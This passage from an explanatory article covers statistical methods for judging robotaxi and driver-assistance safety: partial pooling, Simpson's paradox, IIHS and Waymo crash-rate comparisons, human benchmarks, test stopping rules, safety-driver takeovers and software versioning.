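The estimate for dry days rises only slightly, from 1 to 1.2. There were no crashes in snow, but 2.5 is a much more sensible estimate for snow than zero, and it comes entirely from data from driving in other weather.

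The last row shows how borrowing can mislead. Three crashes in 200,000 miles may be bad luck, or the vehicle may crash five times as often in snow as on average. The formula gives snow's own record a weight of only one sixth, which produces an estimate of 5 crashes per million miles. If the true rate is 15 and snow makes up 10% of use, with the rest split equally among the other three conditions, the analyst would report an overall rate of 3.2 crashes per million miles instead of 4.2.

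Snow hides lane markings and reduces grip, so the analyst had good reason to expect it to differ from the other conditions before seeing the crash data. The formula assumes there was no such reason, which makes including snow in the family the weak point. Three conditions are also far too few to show how different a fourth might be. An analyst could leave snow out of the family, or add information that predicts its risk, such as how often the vehicle brakes hard in snow.

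### How well borrowing works on real data

Highway engineers have long used a form of partial pooling, called Empirical Bayes, to find dangerous roads. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) gives an example in which similar roads would have 4 crashes a year and one particular road had 12. With a weight of five ninths on the similar roads, the estimate for that road is about 7.5. The paper then fits a fuller hierarchical model to crash records from Ohio, with seven classes of road. Partial pooling predicted crashes on individual roads much better than a model that treated all seven classes alike, by about 21 standard errors. This is good evidence against complete pooling. It is less informative about sparse strata, because all seven classes had plenty of data and the comparison did not include a model with entirely separate estimates.

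*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies an insurance version of partial pooling to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. These are crashes that Waymo had to report, regardless of severity or fault.

| City | Crashes | Own rate per million miles | Weight on own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
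| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin had the highest crash rate of the four cities, but after pooling it looks the same as Los Angeles and San Francisco. If Austin's true rate were 6.12, we would expect about 45 crashes there, and chance alone would almost never produce the 74 observed. The method gives Austin's own rate little weight because crash rates varied a lot between software versions and periods within each city, and it treats that variation as noise.

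However, Austin's high rate could be a mistake. The study had no mileage by city for those months, so it divided an estimated total using each city's share of all Waymo's driving to the end of 2025, which gave Austin 6.3% of the miles. Austin's share of new miles in the first half of 2026 was 11%, and using that share would lower its rate to 5.8, below the pooled estimate. Partial pooling might then have moved Austin's estimate in the right direction by accident. The method adjusts a high rate in the same way whether the city is dangerous or its mileage figure is wrong, and an analyst who saw only the final column would have no reason to investigate either possibility.

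The study also tests borrowing more from similar cities, judging similarity by roads, population and human crashes. Austin and Phoenix are the most similar of the four cities by this measure, at 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical, yet their crash rates are the furthest apart. When the researcher hid each city in turn and predicted it from the other three, borrowing by similarity did no better than treating all cities as equally related. Simulations suggested that, even if the similarities were correct, about twelve cities would be needed for an 80% chance of showing an advantage over a simpler measure of similarity. The study found that partial pooling predicts a hidden city far better than using a single rate for all cities, which is complete pooling, although the study's summary labels it "no pooling".

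### Which conditions belong together

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies partial pooling to the AI systems behind chatbots. It groups tasks by the skills involved, so results in Python programming inform the estimate for C++, but results in coding don't affect the estimate for legal questions. It then weights the estimates by each task's expected share of use, so it can pool evidence about failure rates without treating the mix of tasks in the tests as the mix expected in use.

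*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used this model to assess three AI systems that read hazard statements for chemicals from web pages. On pages with a single statement, two of the systems each completed 20 runs without a failure. But the highest estimate of the failure probability on those pages, across the range of priors considered, was 7.6% for the first system and 13.7% for the second. The difference came from pages with several statements, where the first system never failed in 70 runs and the second failed 30 times.

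That may be a reasonable warning about a generally weaker system. But in each of those 30 failures the system left out one of several statements, and that mistake may be much less likely on a page with only one statement. The runs were also less informative than they look, because the researchers submitted just nine chemicals, ten times each.

A road tester can apply the same reasoning to faults. Light and heavy rain can probably be modelled together, because water on the cameras and longer braking distances affect both. City streets and freeways have less in common. A car's failures to give way to pedestrians are weak evidence of how it will handle a construction closure on a freeway, and so are years of good city driving.

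If the developer suspects that one stratum's crash rate differs from the others, driving more test miles there is the best protection against being misled by data borrowed from the other strata. If the true rate in snow is 15 crashes per million miles, the partially pooled estimate averages 5 after 200,000 snowy miles, 11 after 2 million and 13.9 after 10 million.

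## What do robotaxi crash records show when separated by city and road type?

Outsiders need both crash counts and mileage to calculate a crash rate for each kind of driving. Federal regulators collect crash reports but not mileage, so comparisons across states depend on the mileage that companies choose to publish. IIHS found that Waymo was the only robotaxi company with enough public mileage to rate. Waymo reports its driverless miles by city, so outsiders can break down its crash rates mainly by city. Its published comparisons cover all roads except freeways.

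### How a total can reverse every city's result

Suppose human drivers crash 2 times per million miles in an easy city and 8 times in a hard one. They do 80% of their driving in the easy city, so their overall rate is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 crashes per million miles

A robotaxi fleet crashes 1.5 times per million miles in the easy city and 5 times in the hard one, so it is safer than people in both. But it does 80% of its driving in the hard city, where most of its customers are. Its overall rate is

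0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.3 crashes per million miles

Based on the totals alone, the fleet seems to crash about a third more often than human drivers. This is another example of Simpson's paradox, this time in a comparison with human drivers instead of a rival company.

An analyst can correct the comparison by weighting the human crash rates by the fleet's mix of cities. Human drivers would then crash 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 times per million miles, and the fleet's rate is 37% lower. Alternatively, the analyst can weight the fleet's rates by the human mix, which gives 2.2 crashes per million miles against 3.2 for people, or 31% lower. Both comparisons are fair. The first estimates the share of crashes avoided where the fleet actually drove, and the second estimates the share that would be avoided if the fleet took over the driving that people do now. If future customers will split their miles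 evenly between the cities, the fleet's rate is 3.25 against 5 for people, or 35% lower.

### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS released the main independent study of Waymo's record in July 2026. It covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers' first problem was that the human and robotaxi records cover different events. The human records contain crashes that police wrote up. During most of those years, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to federal regulators, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The researchers began with 1,692 federal records, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then removed incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads, involved manual driving or lacked a usable description, which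 left 736.

For each of these crashes, three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the car. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
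|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | −87% to +274% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −75% to −60% |

(Rates are vehicles in crashes per million miles. The study gives an interval only for the total. The city intervals are calculated here from its counts, treating the human rates as exact.)

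Waymo had too few crashes in Austin for a useful comparison with human drivers. It had 2, and at the human rate it would have had 1.9. With one fewer, its rate would have been about half the human rate. In San Francisco, the interval only just excludes a crash rate equal to that of human drivers.

The Waymo and human totals in the last row weight the cities differently, as in the invented example. San Francisco accounts for 32% of Waymo's miles but only 12% of the human miles. Weighting the human city rates by Waymo's miles lowers the human total from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%. The paradox can distort such comparisons, but it had little effect on this one.

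The definition of a crash matters far more. The researchers judged 25 of the 64 crashes definitely reportable and the other 39 possibly reportable. Counting only the 25 would have put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate, while counting all 372 driverless crashes in the sample would have put it about 83% above. Counting all 372 would be unfair to Waymo, because human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. Counting only the 25 would unfairly favour Waymo if many of the 39 were crashes that people do report. The researchers included the 39 to be cautious, and they checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the federal records. They found such signs in 68% of the definitely reportable crashes, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 16% of the rest.

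Jang names three pitfalls in the federal records. One is that companies describe the operator inconsistently. All the driverless Waymo crashes in the study list the operator as "none", while all the driverless Cruise crashes list a remote operator or assistant, so an analyst who searched only for "none" would miss every Cruise crash. Another is towing, since a minor knock to a sensor can leave a driverless car unable to continue. The third is that many of the cars are empty.

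Empty cars especially affect the injury figures. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer crashes with injuries or deaths per mile than for human drivers, but the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Twenty-five of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 when the car was occupied. Some of the reduction therefore comes from having fewer people in the car to hurt, which benefits the public but doesn't mean the software drives better.

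The Drive's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* objects that 64 crashes is not a very big dataset. This objection is strong for the city results but weak for the total, whose interval stays well away from zero. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the result but considers the average human driver too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues partly agree. Their human rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and they write that beating those rates doesn't by itself make a deployment safe.

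### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's larger and more recent record covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and was still the company's latest in late November. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Area | Miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
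|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −78% to −62% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −93% to −87% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −74% to −55% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | −92% to −71% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | −95% to −74% |
| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −85% to −79% |

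(The intervals are recalculated here from the published rates and mileage, again treating the benchmarks as exact.)

The human benchmark of 3.77 is the average of the city benchmarks weighted by Waymo's miles in each city, so the total avoids the reversal in the invented example. Waymo (2025) calls this method "mileage blended" in the notes to an earlier release.

The total still depends heavily on San Francisco. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over Waymo's miles, including 553 in San Francisco, where Waymo drove only 30% of those miles. The reduction in the other four areas is 73%. If San Francisco's benchmark were twice as high as it should be, correcting it would make the overall reduction 76%.

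Waymo reports an 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. This supports the injury result, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes with a serious injury or a death fell by 95% (interval roughly 85% to 99%), with 3 crashes compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. The count of 3 could rise, because Waymo leaves a crash's status as unknown until it obtains the police report.

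Waymo weights human crash rates by area and doesn't know which routes individual drivers took. The matching is therefore looser than Quartz (2026) suggested when it described the previous release, which covered miles through March, as a comparison with people driving identical routes. Quartz also reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. This limits where the results apply but doesn't undermine them for those roads.

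### Why San Francisco comes out both worst and best

Among the three cities with more than a few crashes, San Francisco has the smallest reduction in the IIHS study and the largest in Waymo's data. Chance can't explain this difference. A change in the cars can't explain it either, because Waymo had already reported large reductions in San Francisco in 2024.

Most of the explanation lies in how human crashes are reported. In the IIHS data, 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury or a death, compared with 44% in Los Angeles, 41% in Austin and 29% in Phoenix. San Francisco's crashes are unlikely to be that much more harmful than those elsewhere. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* that California's police forces must send the state reports of injury crashes, but not of crashes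 that only damage property. Some forces send few or no reports of property-damage crashes, which lowers the recorded human crash rate and makes Waymo look worse by comparison.

We can largely avoid this problem by using only the crashes with injuries or deaths in the IIHS study:

| City | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, crashes with injuries or deaths | Waymo crashes with injuries or deaths |
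|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% | 82% | 7 |
| San Francisco | 35% | 76% | 5 |
| Los Angeles | 71% | 78% | 2 |

The gap between the cities nearly disappears. The counts are too small to prove that Waymo's advantage is the same everywhere, but the 35% probably reflects Californian paperwork more than driving in San Francisco.

Waymo estimates a 90% reduction in injury crashes, compared with 76% from IIHS, because its human benchmark is about five times as high, at 6.71 crashes per million miles against 1.28. Waymo multiplies its benchmark by about 1.5 to account for unreported injury crashes, and by roughly another 1.4 because its cars drive in the riskier parts of the city, which together explain a factor of about two. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo used the denser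 county of San Francisco, where most of its cars in the region drove during the IIHS study. Waymo also reports a higher crash rate for its own cars than IIHS does, at 0.67 per million miles against 0.31, because it counts minor injuries that the IIHS researchers thought people wouldn't report.

### How analysts match human drivers to a fleet

Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, built benchmarks for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They excluded freeway driving, heavy trucks and motorcycles from both the crash counts and the mileage, because robotaxis in service at the time were passenger cars driving on surface streets. They then corrected for crashes missing from police records.

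The size of this correction depends on the kind of crash. An estimate for the federal government found that 32% of non-fatal injury crashes go unreported, so an analyst has to multiply the recorded number by 1 / (1 − 0.32), or 1.47. For crashes that only damage property, the same source estimates that 60% go unreported, which means multiplying by 2.5. A study that recorded volunteers' driving put that share at 84%, which means multiplying by 6.25. A benchmark for these minor crashes can differ by a factor of 2.5 depending on which study the analyst uses. Injury crashes allow a more stable comparison, though a national figure of 32% may not be accurate for every city.

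County averages still hide differences between neighbourhoods. For the "dynamic benchmarks" described earlier, Chen and colleagues weight each small area's human crash rate by how much Waymo drives there. How much this changes the benchmark depends on the county and the severity of the crash.

| Human crashes | San Francisco | Phoenix | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | +38% | +14% | +21% |
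| Any injury | +38% | +19% | +34% |
| Airbag deployed | +32% | +12% | +24% |
| Serious injury or death | +47% | +20% | −1% |
| Death | +10% | +16% | −7% |

The changes in the last row are uncertain because deaths are rare. For San Francisco, the 90% interval runs from −12% to +34%. The data therefore don't justify applying a correction based on common crashes to fatal ones. In Los Angeles, the areas where Waymo operates had more injury crashes per mile than the county average but no clear excess of serious ones.

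The adjustment can also differ between two fleets of the same company, so a benchmark calculated for one may be wrong for the other. Waymo's older Chrysler minivans operated only in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and adjusting for where they drove changed the human rate of police-reported crashes by just 1%. The same adjustment raised the rate by 14% for the Jaguars that served a wider area, including downtown Phoenix.

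Adjusting for time of day in San Francisco had smaller effects, from a 2% decrease for deaths to a 16% increase for crashes in which an airbag deployed. Waymo's published benchmarks adjust for location but not for time of day.

All these adjustments come from Waymo employees, and most of them make Waymo look better. The next table shows how much the injury-crash result depends on them by taking them out, using the location factors from Chen and colleagues. Those factors date from 2024, so the results are approximate.

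| City | Reduction as published | Without the location adjustment | Without the location or reporting adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Phoenix | 71% | 66% | 49% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 53% | 32% |

The reduction in Los Angeles falls by half, but even there the 95% interval runs from 12% to 48%, so Waymo's rate stays below the human rate. The last column is too harsh on Waymo, since some human injury crashes certainly go unreported. Waymo's adjustments affect the published percentages but not the direction of the result.

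Another approach is to observe human drivers who do the same job. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) describes the institute's study of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. National crash records include the type of road, but national mileage figures lack the same detail, so the institute collected crash and mileage data from the same cars.

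Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* covers 5.6 million miles driven by human ridehail drivers in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, mostly on roads with limits of 35 mph or less. The drivers had 64.9 crashes of any size per million miles, about 20 times the national rate of police-reported crashes. Much of that gap comes from minor crashes that are never reported to the police, so the factor of 20 doesn't measure how hard it is to drive in San Francisco. The rate of crashes with a meaningful risk of injury was 11.76 per million miles, based on 66 crashes, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 15.

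The study matched the city, the roads and the type of work better than police data could. But Cruise and its owner GM took part in it, Cruise developed the statistical model that corrected for missed crashes, and the study covered the roads where Cruise first planned to operate. Cruise also halved the rate of 64.9 to estimate the crashes for which the human driver was mainly responsible, assuming that drivers share responsibility equally on average. A robotaxi company that uses the halved figure has to judge responsibility for its own crashes by the same standard.

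### When easy miles flatter a system

The invented fleet at the start of this section looked worse than it was because it drove mostly in the hard city. A second invented fleet crashes more often than people do in both cities, at 2.4 times per million miles in the easy city and 9 in the hard one. If it does 95% of its driving in the easy city, its overall rate is 2.73, which is 15% below the human average of 3.2.

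Driver-assistance systems raise this problem because people use many of them mainly on freeways. Recall that the human rate of fatal crashes in large urban areas is 2.3 times as high on surface streets. Suppose that people do 30% of their driving on freeways, and that they use an assistance system for which freeways make up 90% of the miles. Suppose also that driving with the system is exactly as safe as driving without it on each kind of road. If the freeway rate is 1, the averages are

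people: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2.3 = 1.91

system: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 1.13

The system appears to cut fatal crashes by 41% although it prevents none.

The best-known case is Tesla's published crash rates for driving with Autopilot on and off. Comparing the two rates partly compares freeways with city streets. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examines Tesla's later revision of these rates. A fair comparison would need Autopilot's crashes and miles on each type of road, or at least the share of its miles driven on freeways, so that an analyst could calculate the human crash rate for the same mix of roads.

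Autopilot requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, so even a well-matched crash rate would measure a human and a machine driving together and couldn't support a claim about a driverless car. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough driverless mileage data, so a similar comparison with Tesla's robotaxis isn't possible.

### The missing freeways

Teoh and colleagues excluded the 22% of human crashes in police records that happened on freeways and interstates, because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use those roads at the time. Waymo has since carried passengers on freeways, but says it has too few miles there for a statistical comparison.

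*From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extends the earlier benchmarks from surface streets to freeways, and *High Resolution Urban Fatal Crash Rate Benchmarks* separates fatal crashes in 50 urban areas by road type and time. But no one has published a driverless crash rate on freeways to compare with these benchmarks.

Crash records from surface streets can't show how safe the vehicles are on faster roads, because the kinds of crashes that happen vary with speed. Among the automated vehicles that Teoh and colleagues studied, 18% of crashes on roads with limits of 25 mph or less were serious enough that a person might have called the police. On roads with limits above 45 mph, the figure was 44%, although only 16 crashes happened there. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This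 probably reflects where Waymo drives, but nobody outside the company can check, because it doesn't publish mileage by speed limit.

### From past service to expected use

Waymo's driverless miles come mainly from carrying customers and driving empty between rides, and nobody chose the mix of miles to expose faults. For that service in that period, the test profile is therefore practically the same as the operational profile, so the pooled rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles needs no weighting.

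Waymo's safety data give mileage only for driving without a human driver, so they leave out the test miles that Waymo chose for their difficulty. IIHS counted 89 reportable Waymo crashes, 25 of which happened under human supervision, but the safety data don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for supervised driving. California requires companies to report their supervised test miles in the state, so outsiders can estimate a crash rate for Waymo's testing there. Waymo's safety data alone can't show whether testing more in hard conditions predicted the cars' later performance.

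The record can support a claim about a different mix of the same five areas. Waymo's injury crash rates range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If the rate in each area stays the same, the overall rate will stay within that range, and moving cars between the areas can't raise it by more than about 30%. The comparison with human drivers is less stable, because their benchmark rates range from 1.95 to 6.71. If a service shifted from San Francisco to Los Angeles, its advertised reduction in injury crashes would fall from 90% towards 65%, mostly because the human benchmark is lower in Los Angeles.

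Crash rates in wet and dry weather can't be compared without knowing the miles driven in each. In the IIHS study, 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads. If 5% of Waymo's miles were wet, its crash rate was about 40% lower on wet roads than on dry ones. If only 1% were wet, its crash rate was about three times as high on wet roads. The study doesn't report how much Waymo drove in the wet, and two crashes would be too few for a firm conclusion even if it did.

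The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 figure is based on only 16 crashes, and the data are consistent with no improvement. Recent versions strongly influence the newer figures, because Waymo drove 37% of its 271.3 million miles in the first half of 2026.

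## What must testers fix, record and disclose for the claim to hold?

The same test miles can support very different claims, depending on how the developer sorts the miles, which crashes count and when the test ends. A developer who decides these things after seeing the crashes can choose whatever makes the vehicle look safest. The claim also depends on records that many testers don't keep, such as which software version drove each mile and what would have happened if a safety driver hadn't taken over.

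### What to settle before the first mile

Before the test starts, the developer should write down the strata, each stratum's share of expected use, the definition of a failure, the number of miles to drive in each stratum and the rule for ending the test. If a regulator or an outside assessor holds a dated copy, others can check that nothing changed later.

The half-and-half test shows how much a small change in the definition of "hard" can matter. Its one easy crash accounts for 0.9 of the weighted rate of 3.4 crashes per million miles, while each hard crash accounts for only 0.1. Suppose "hard" includes all driving after a fixed time in the evening, and the easy crash happened ten minutes before it. Moving the cut-off ten minutes earlier would make that crash a hard one and lower the weighted rate to 2.6, with hardly any change in the mileage. The analyst could easily defend the new cut-off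 because it was already getting dark.

Testers can abuse the definition of a failure in the same way. Leaving out one crash in easy conditions because it only scraped a bumper lowers the estimate as much as leaving out nine crashes in hard conditions. The people who decide whether an incident counts should therefore follow a written rule, and they shouldn't know which stratum the incident belongs to.

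### Stopping after a good run

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle crashes at most once per million miles. By the 3/N formula, this takes 3 million miles without a crash. If the vehicle crashes after 2 million miles, the developer might blame bad luck and restart the count. A vehicle that averages one crash per million miles has only a 5% chance of completing any one attempt, but with unlimited attempts it is certain to succeed eventually. On average this takes 19 million miles and 19 crashes. If the developer then reports only the last 3 million miles, the record shows no crashes but does not support the claim of 95% confidence.

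Extending the test after a crash has the same effect, but milder. A vehicle at the limit has a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without a crash, and the same chance of driving 4.74 million miles with at most one. If the developer plans the shorter test but extends it to the longer one after a crash, the vehicle's chance of passing rises to 7.6%. A second extension, to 6.30 million miles with at most two crashes, raises it to 9.4%.

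Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give this as the reason a developer can't extend an ordinary significance test. After a failure that matters, the developer has to modify the system and start a new test. Starting again is sound if the modification works. If it changes nothing, each new test repeats the last one on what is effectively the same system and leaves out the earlier failures, so the developer should disclose every earlier attempt along with the successful one.

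A sequential test allows the developer to look at the results at any time. The best-known version, devised by Abraham Wald, compares how probable the record so far would be under two different failure rates, and it ends when the ratio passes a limit fixed beforehand. For the requirement of one crash per million miles, the developer might compare rates of 1 and 0.5, accepting a 5% chance of passing a vehicle at the limit and a 20% chance of failing one that is twice as good. The vehicle then passes once it has driven

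5.5 + 1.4 × (number of crashes) million miles

A vehicle fails this test if crashes come too quickly, for example three in the first million miles. A vehicle with no crashes needs 5.5 million miles to pass, compared with 3 million under the fixed test. However, a crash adds 1.4 million miles to the requirement, rather than ending the attempt as it would under the fixed test.

Betschinske and colleagues warn that both rates must meet the requirement. They criticise an earlier proposal that compared the acceptable rate with a worse one, because that comparison needs fewer miles but doesn't limit the chance of passing an unacceptable vehicle to the intended level. Wald's test also tracks only one failure rate, so a developer who uses it for a claim about all driving must keep the mix of miles the same as in expected use throughout the test.

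### Crashes that safety drivers prevent

Most testing in hard conditions takes place with a safety driver, whose job is to prevent the crashes that the test is supposed to count. Safety drivers intervene more often in hard conditions, so the crash count there can be well below what it would be if the vehicle drove alone.

Suppose that safety drivers prevent 20 of the 25 crashes in hard conditions in the half-and-half test, and the only crash in easy conditions. That leaves 5 crashes, all in hard conditions. The weighted rate is then 0.5 crashes per million miles, but without safety drivers it would have been 3.4. Multiplying the weighted rate by a standard factor doesn't correct this, because safety drivers may prevent a different proportion of crashes in each stratum. For the same reason, supervised crash counts are a poor basis for assumptions about how much riskier hard conditions are.

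Safety drivers can also remove the hardest miles from the test. If they always take over before a construction zone, the car never drives through one by itself, so the record contains no autonomous miles or crashes from construction zones. The developer should log where and why they drove manually, and either exclude those situations from the claim or test the car in them.

### Why disengagements are a poor substitute

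Zhao and colleagues give several reasons not to measure safety by how often disengagements occur, even though disengagements are far more common than crashes.

The count depends on the safety driver as well as the car. Sometimes the system detects a problem and hands over control, and sometimes the driver takes over because the system has missed one. A nervous driver also takes over when the car would have coped, or because the ride is uncomfortable. If neither the driver nor the system recognises a danger and luck prevents a crash, the count misses the event.

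Drivers' behaviour also changes as the software improves. Drivers who rarely need to step in pay less attention and trust the car more, so they react more slowly when it goes wrong. Disengagements could therefore fall partly because drivers supervise less well. If regulators or investors treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety, the company has a reason to lower it without making the car safer, for instance by telling drivers to intervene less.

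A falling trend in disengagements doesn't establish reliability either. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports and found the models useful for forecasting, but recommend them only for planning further tests. Even after a long run of improvements, the latest update could make the car much worse, and the forecast wouldn't reflect that until failures started to occur.

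California has since abandoned the measure. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies to report every disengagement, and the rates became the industry's best-known statistic. The DMV said in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that it dropped these reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report cases where a test driver takes over because of a system failure. In the January draft text, *Express Terms* (2026), the DMV defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

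The new reports should contain fewer false alarms, but they don't cover everything needed to support a reliability claim. Software can work as designed and still misjudge a situation, and it's unclear whether a takeover in that case follows a "malfunction". A tester should record every takeover and then find out which ones prevented a crash.

### Replaying a takeover

When a safety driver brakes and there is no crash, we can't tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary. The developer has to reconstruct what the car would have done alone, by running the driving software in a simulator from the recorded scene just before the takeover and checking whether the simulated car hits anything. Salako and Muhammad describe how Schwall and colleagues did this with data from automated driving on public roads. Schwall's team worked out the path the vehicle would have followed and, where necessary,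 modelled how other road users might have responded.

In the example above, accurate replays would show the 20 hard crashes and the 1 easy crash that safety drivers prevented. Adding them to the 5 real crashes restores the weighted rate of 3.4. If the simulator misses the easy crash, perhaps because its simulated cyclist swerves in time, the weighted rate is only 2.5. Developers should check the replays of easy takeovers most carefully, since there are few of them and each has a large weight.

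Salako and Muhammad caution that the results depend on the model and may not be definitive. A developer can allow for some of this doubt by running each replay many times with different reactions from other road users. A takeover that leads to a collision in 30% of the runs counts as 0.3 of a crash. The developer should publish the real and simulated crashes separately, so readers who distrust the simulator can see how much of the claim depends on it.

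### Which version of the software?

Software updates can produce a weighted rate that doesn't match any actual version of the vehicle. Suppose that, per million miles, version 1 crashes 25 times in hard conditions and once in easy ones. Version 2 handles hard conditions better but has a new fault that appears on easy roads.

| Software | Hard crashes per million miles | Easy crashes per million miles | Weighted rate |
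|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 25 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Version 2 | 15 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Easy miles with version 1, hard miles with version 2 | 15 | 1 | 2.4 |

If the fleet drives its easy miles in summer with version 1 and its hard miles in winter with version 2, the weighted rate is 2.4, almost 30% below the rate of either version. Testing in the opposite order would give 4.3. This can easily happen because snow and heavy rain are seasonal and developers release updates all year.

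The simplest solutions are to freeze the software until the test is over, or to divide each version's miles among the strata in the same way and report each version separately. Both are hard for a company that updates its software often. Zhao and colleagues' calculation for a new city also applies to a new version. In their example, an assessor who is 99% sure that the update is no worse still needs about 19 million more death-free miles. No company could drive that far after every update, so the claim has to rest mainly on evidence about the change.

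Developers can gather some of that evidence by feeding old sensor recordings to the new software. Betschinske and colleagues report that this is common, and that it can replace a new road test provided that only the software has changed and the developer has validated the simulation. Installing a new camera, or just moving an old one, changes what the software receives and makes the old recordings less useful. The people in the recordings were also reacting to how the old software drove, so a replay becomes less realistic as soon as the new version drives differently.

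### When the miles are not independent

The 3/N formula and the gamma method both assume that crashes are independent, but a single fault or storm can cause several.

If the half-and-half test's 25 crashes in hard conditions come in five groups of five, and each group has a single cause, they amount to only five independent events. The variance of the hard-condition crash count is then 125 instead of 25, and the standard error of the weighted rate rises from 1.03 to 1.44 crashes per million miles.

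Clustering affects crash-free records more. If crashes always come in groups of five, N miles without a crash give a 95% upper bound of 3/N groups per mile, which is 15/N crashes per mile. The developer can't detect the clustering from the test, because there were no crashes.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study this problem for software that protects a nuclear power plant. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that the software fails a test and λ, the probability that a failed test is followed by another failure. If λ is 0.8, failures come in runs of five on average, and the bound is again about five times as high. If λ is 1, the software either passes every test or fails every test. Software that fails slightly more than one demand in 10,000 would then have a probability of nearly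 0.9999 of passing all its tests, whether there are a hundred or a million.

Most assessors would not believe in such extreme dependence, but few could rule it out completely. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor have some doubt about independence, and they calculate the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt. If the assessor allows any chance that failures cluster together, this confidence rises as tests without failures accumulate, peaks, and then falls towards zero.

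An invented example shows why. An assessor is 80% sure that a vehicle is good, with 0.3 crashes per million miles. There is a 15% chance that it is bad, with 3 crashes per million miles both in use and in the test. The remaining 5% is the chance that it is just as bad in use but the test can't reveal it.

| Clean test miles | Confidence that the vehicle is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 million | 91% |
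| 5 million | 78% |
| 10 million | 44% |
| 20 million | 4% |

The first million miles without a crash make it unlikely that the vehicle is bad in a way the test can reveal. But after 20 million miles, even the good vehicle should have had about six crashes, so the better explanation for the clean record is now that the test can't reveal them. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may be easier than real use, or that the procedure for detecting failures may be missing them.

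In road testing, the first could mean routes that stay on the quietest streets in each stratum, and the second could mean minor collisions that the car's sensors don't register. A developer can check for both, for instance by comparing test routes with customers' trips and inspecting cars for unexplained damage. If there are crashes, the developer should also report how many separate causes they had. Switching between hard and easy conditions doesn't cause the same problem. Salako and Zhao note that mixing stressful tests with easier ones can make a failure *less* likely to follow another failure, and that this has no noticeable effect on confidence when every test succeeds.

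### What a missing detail in the log can do

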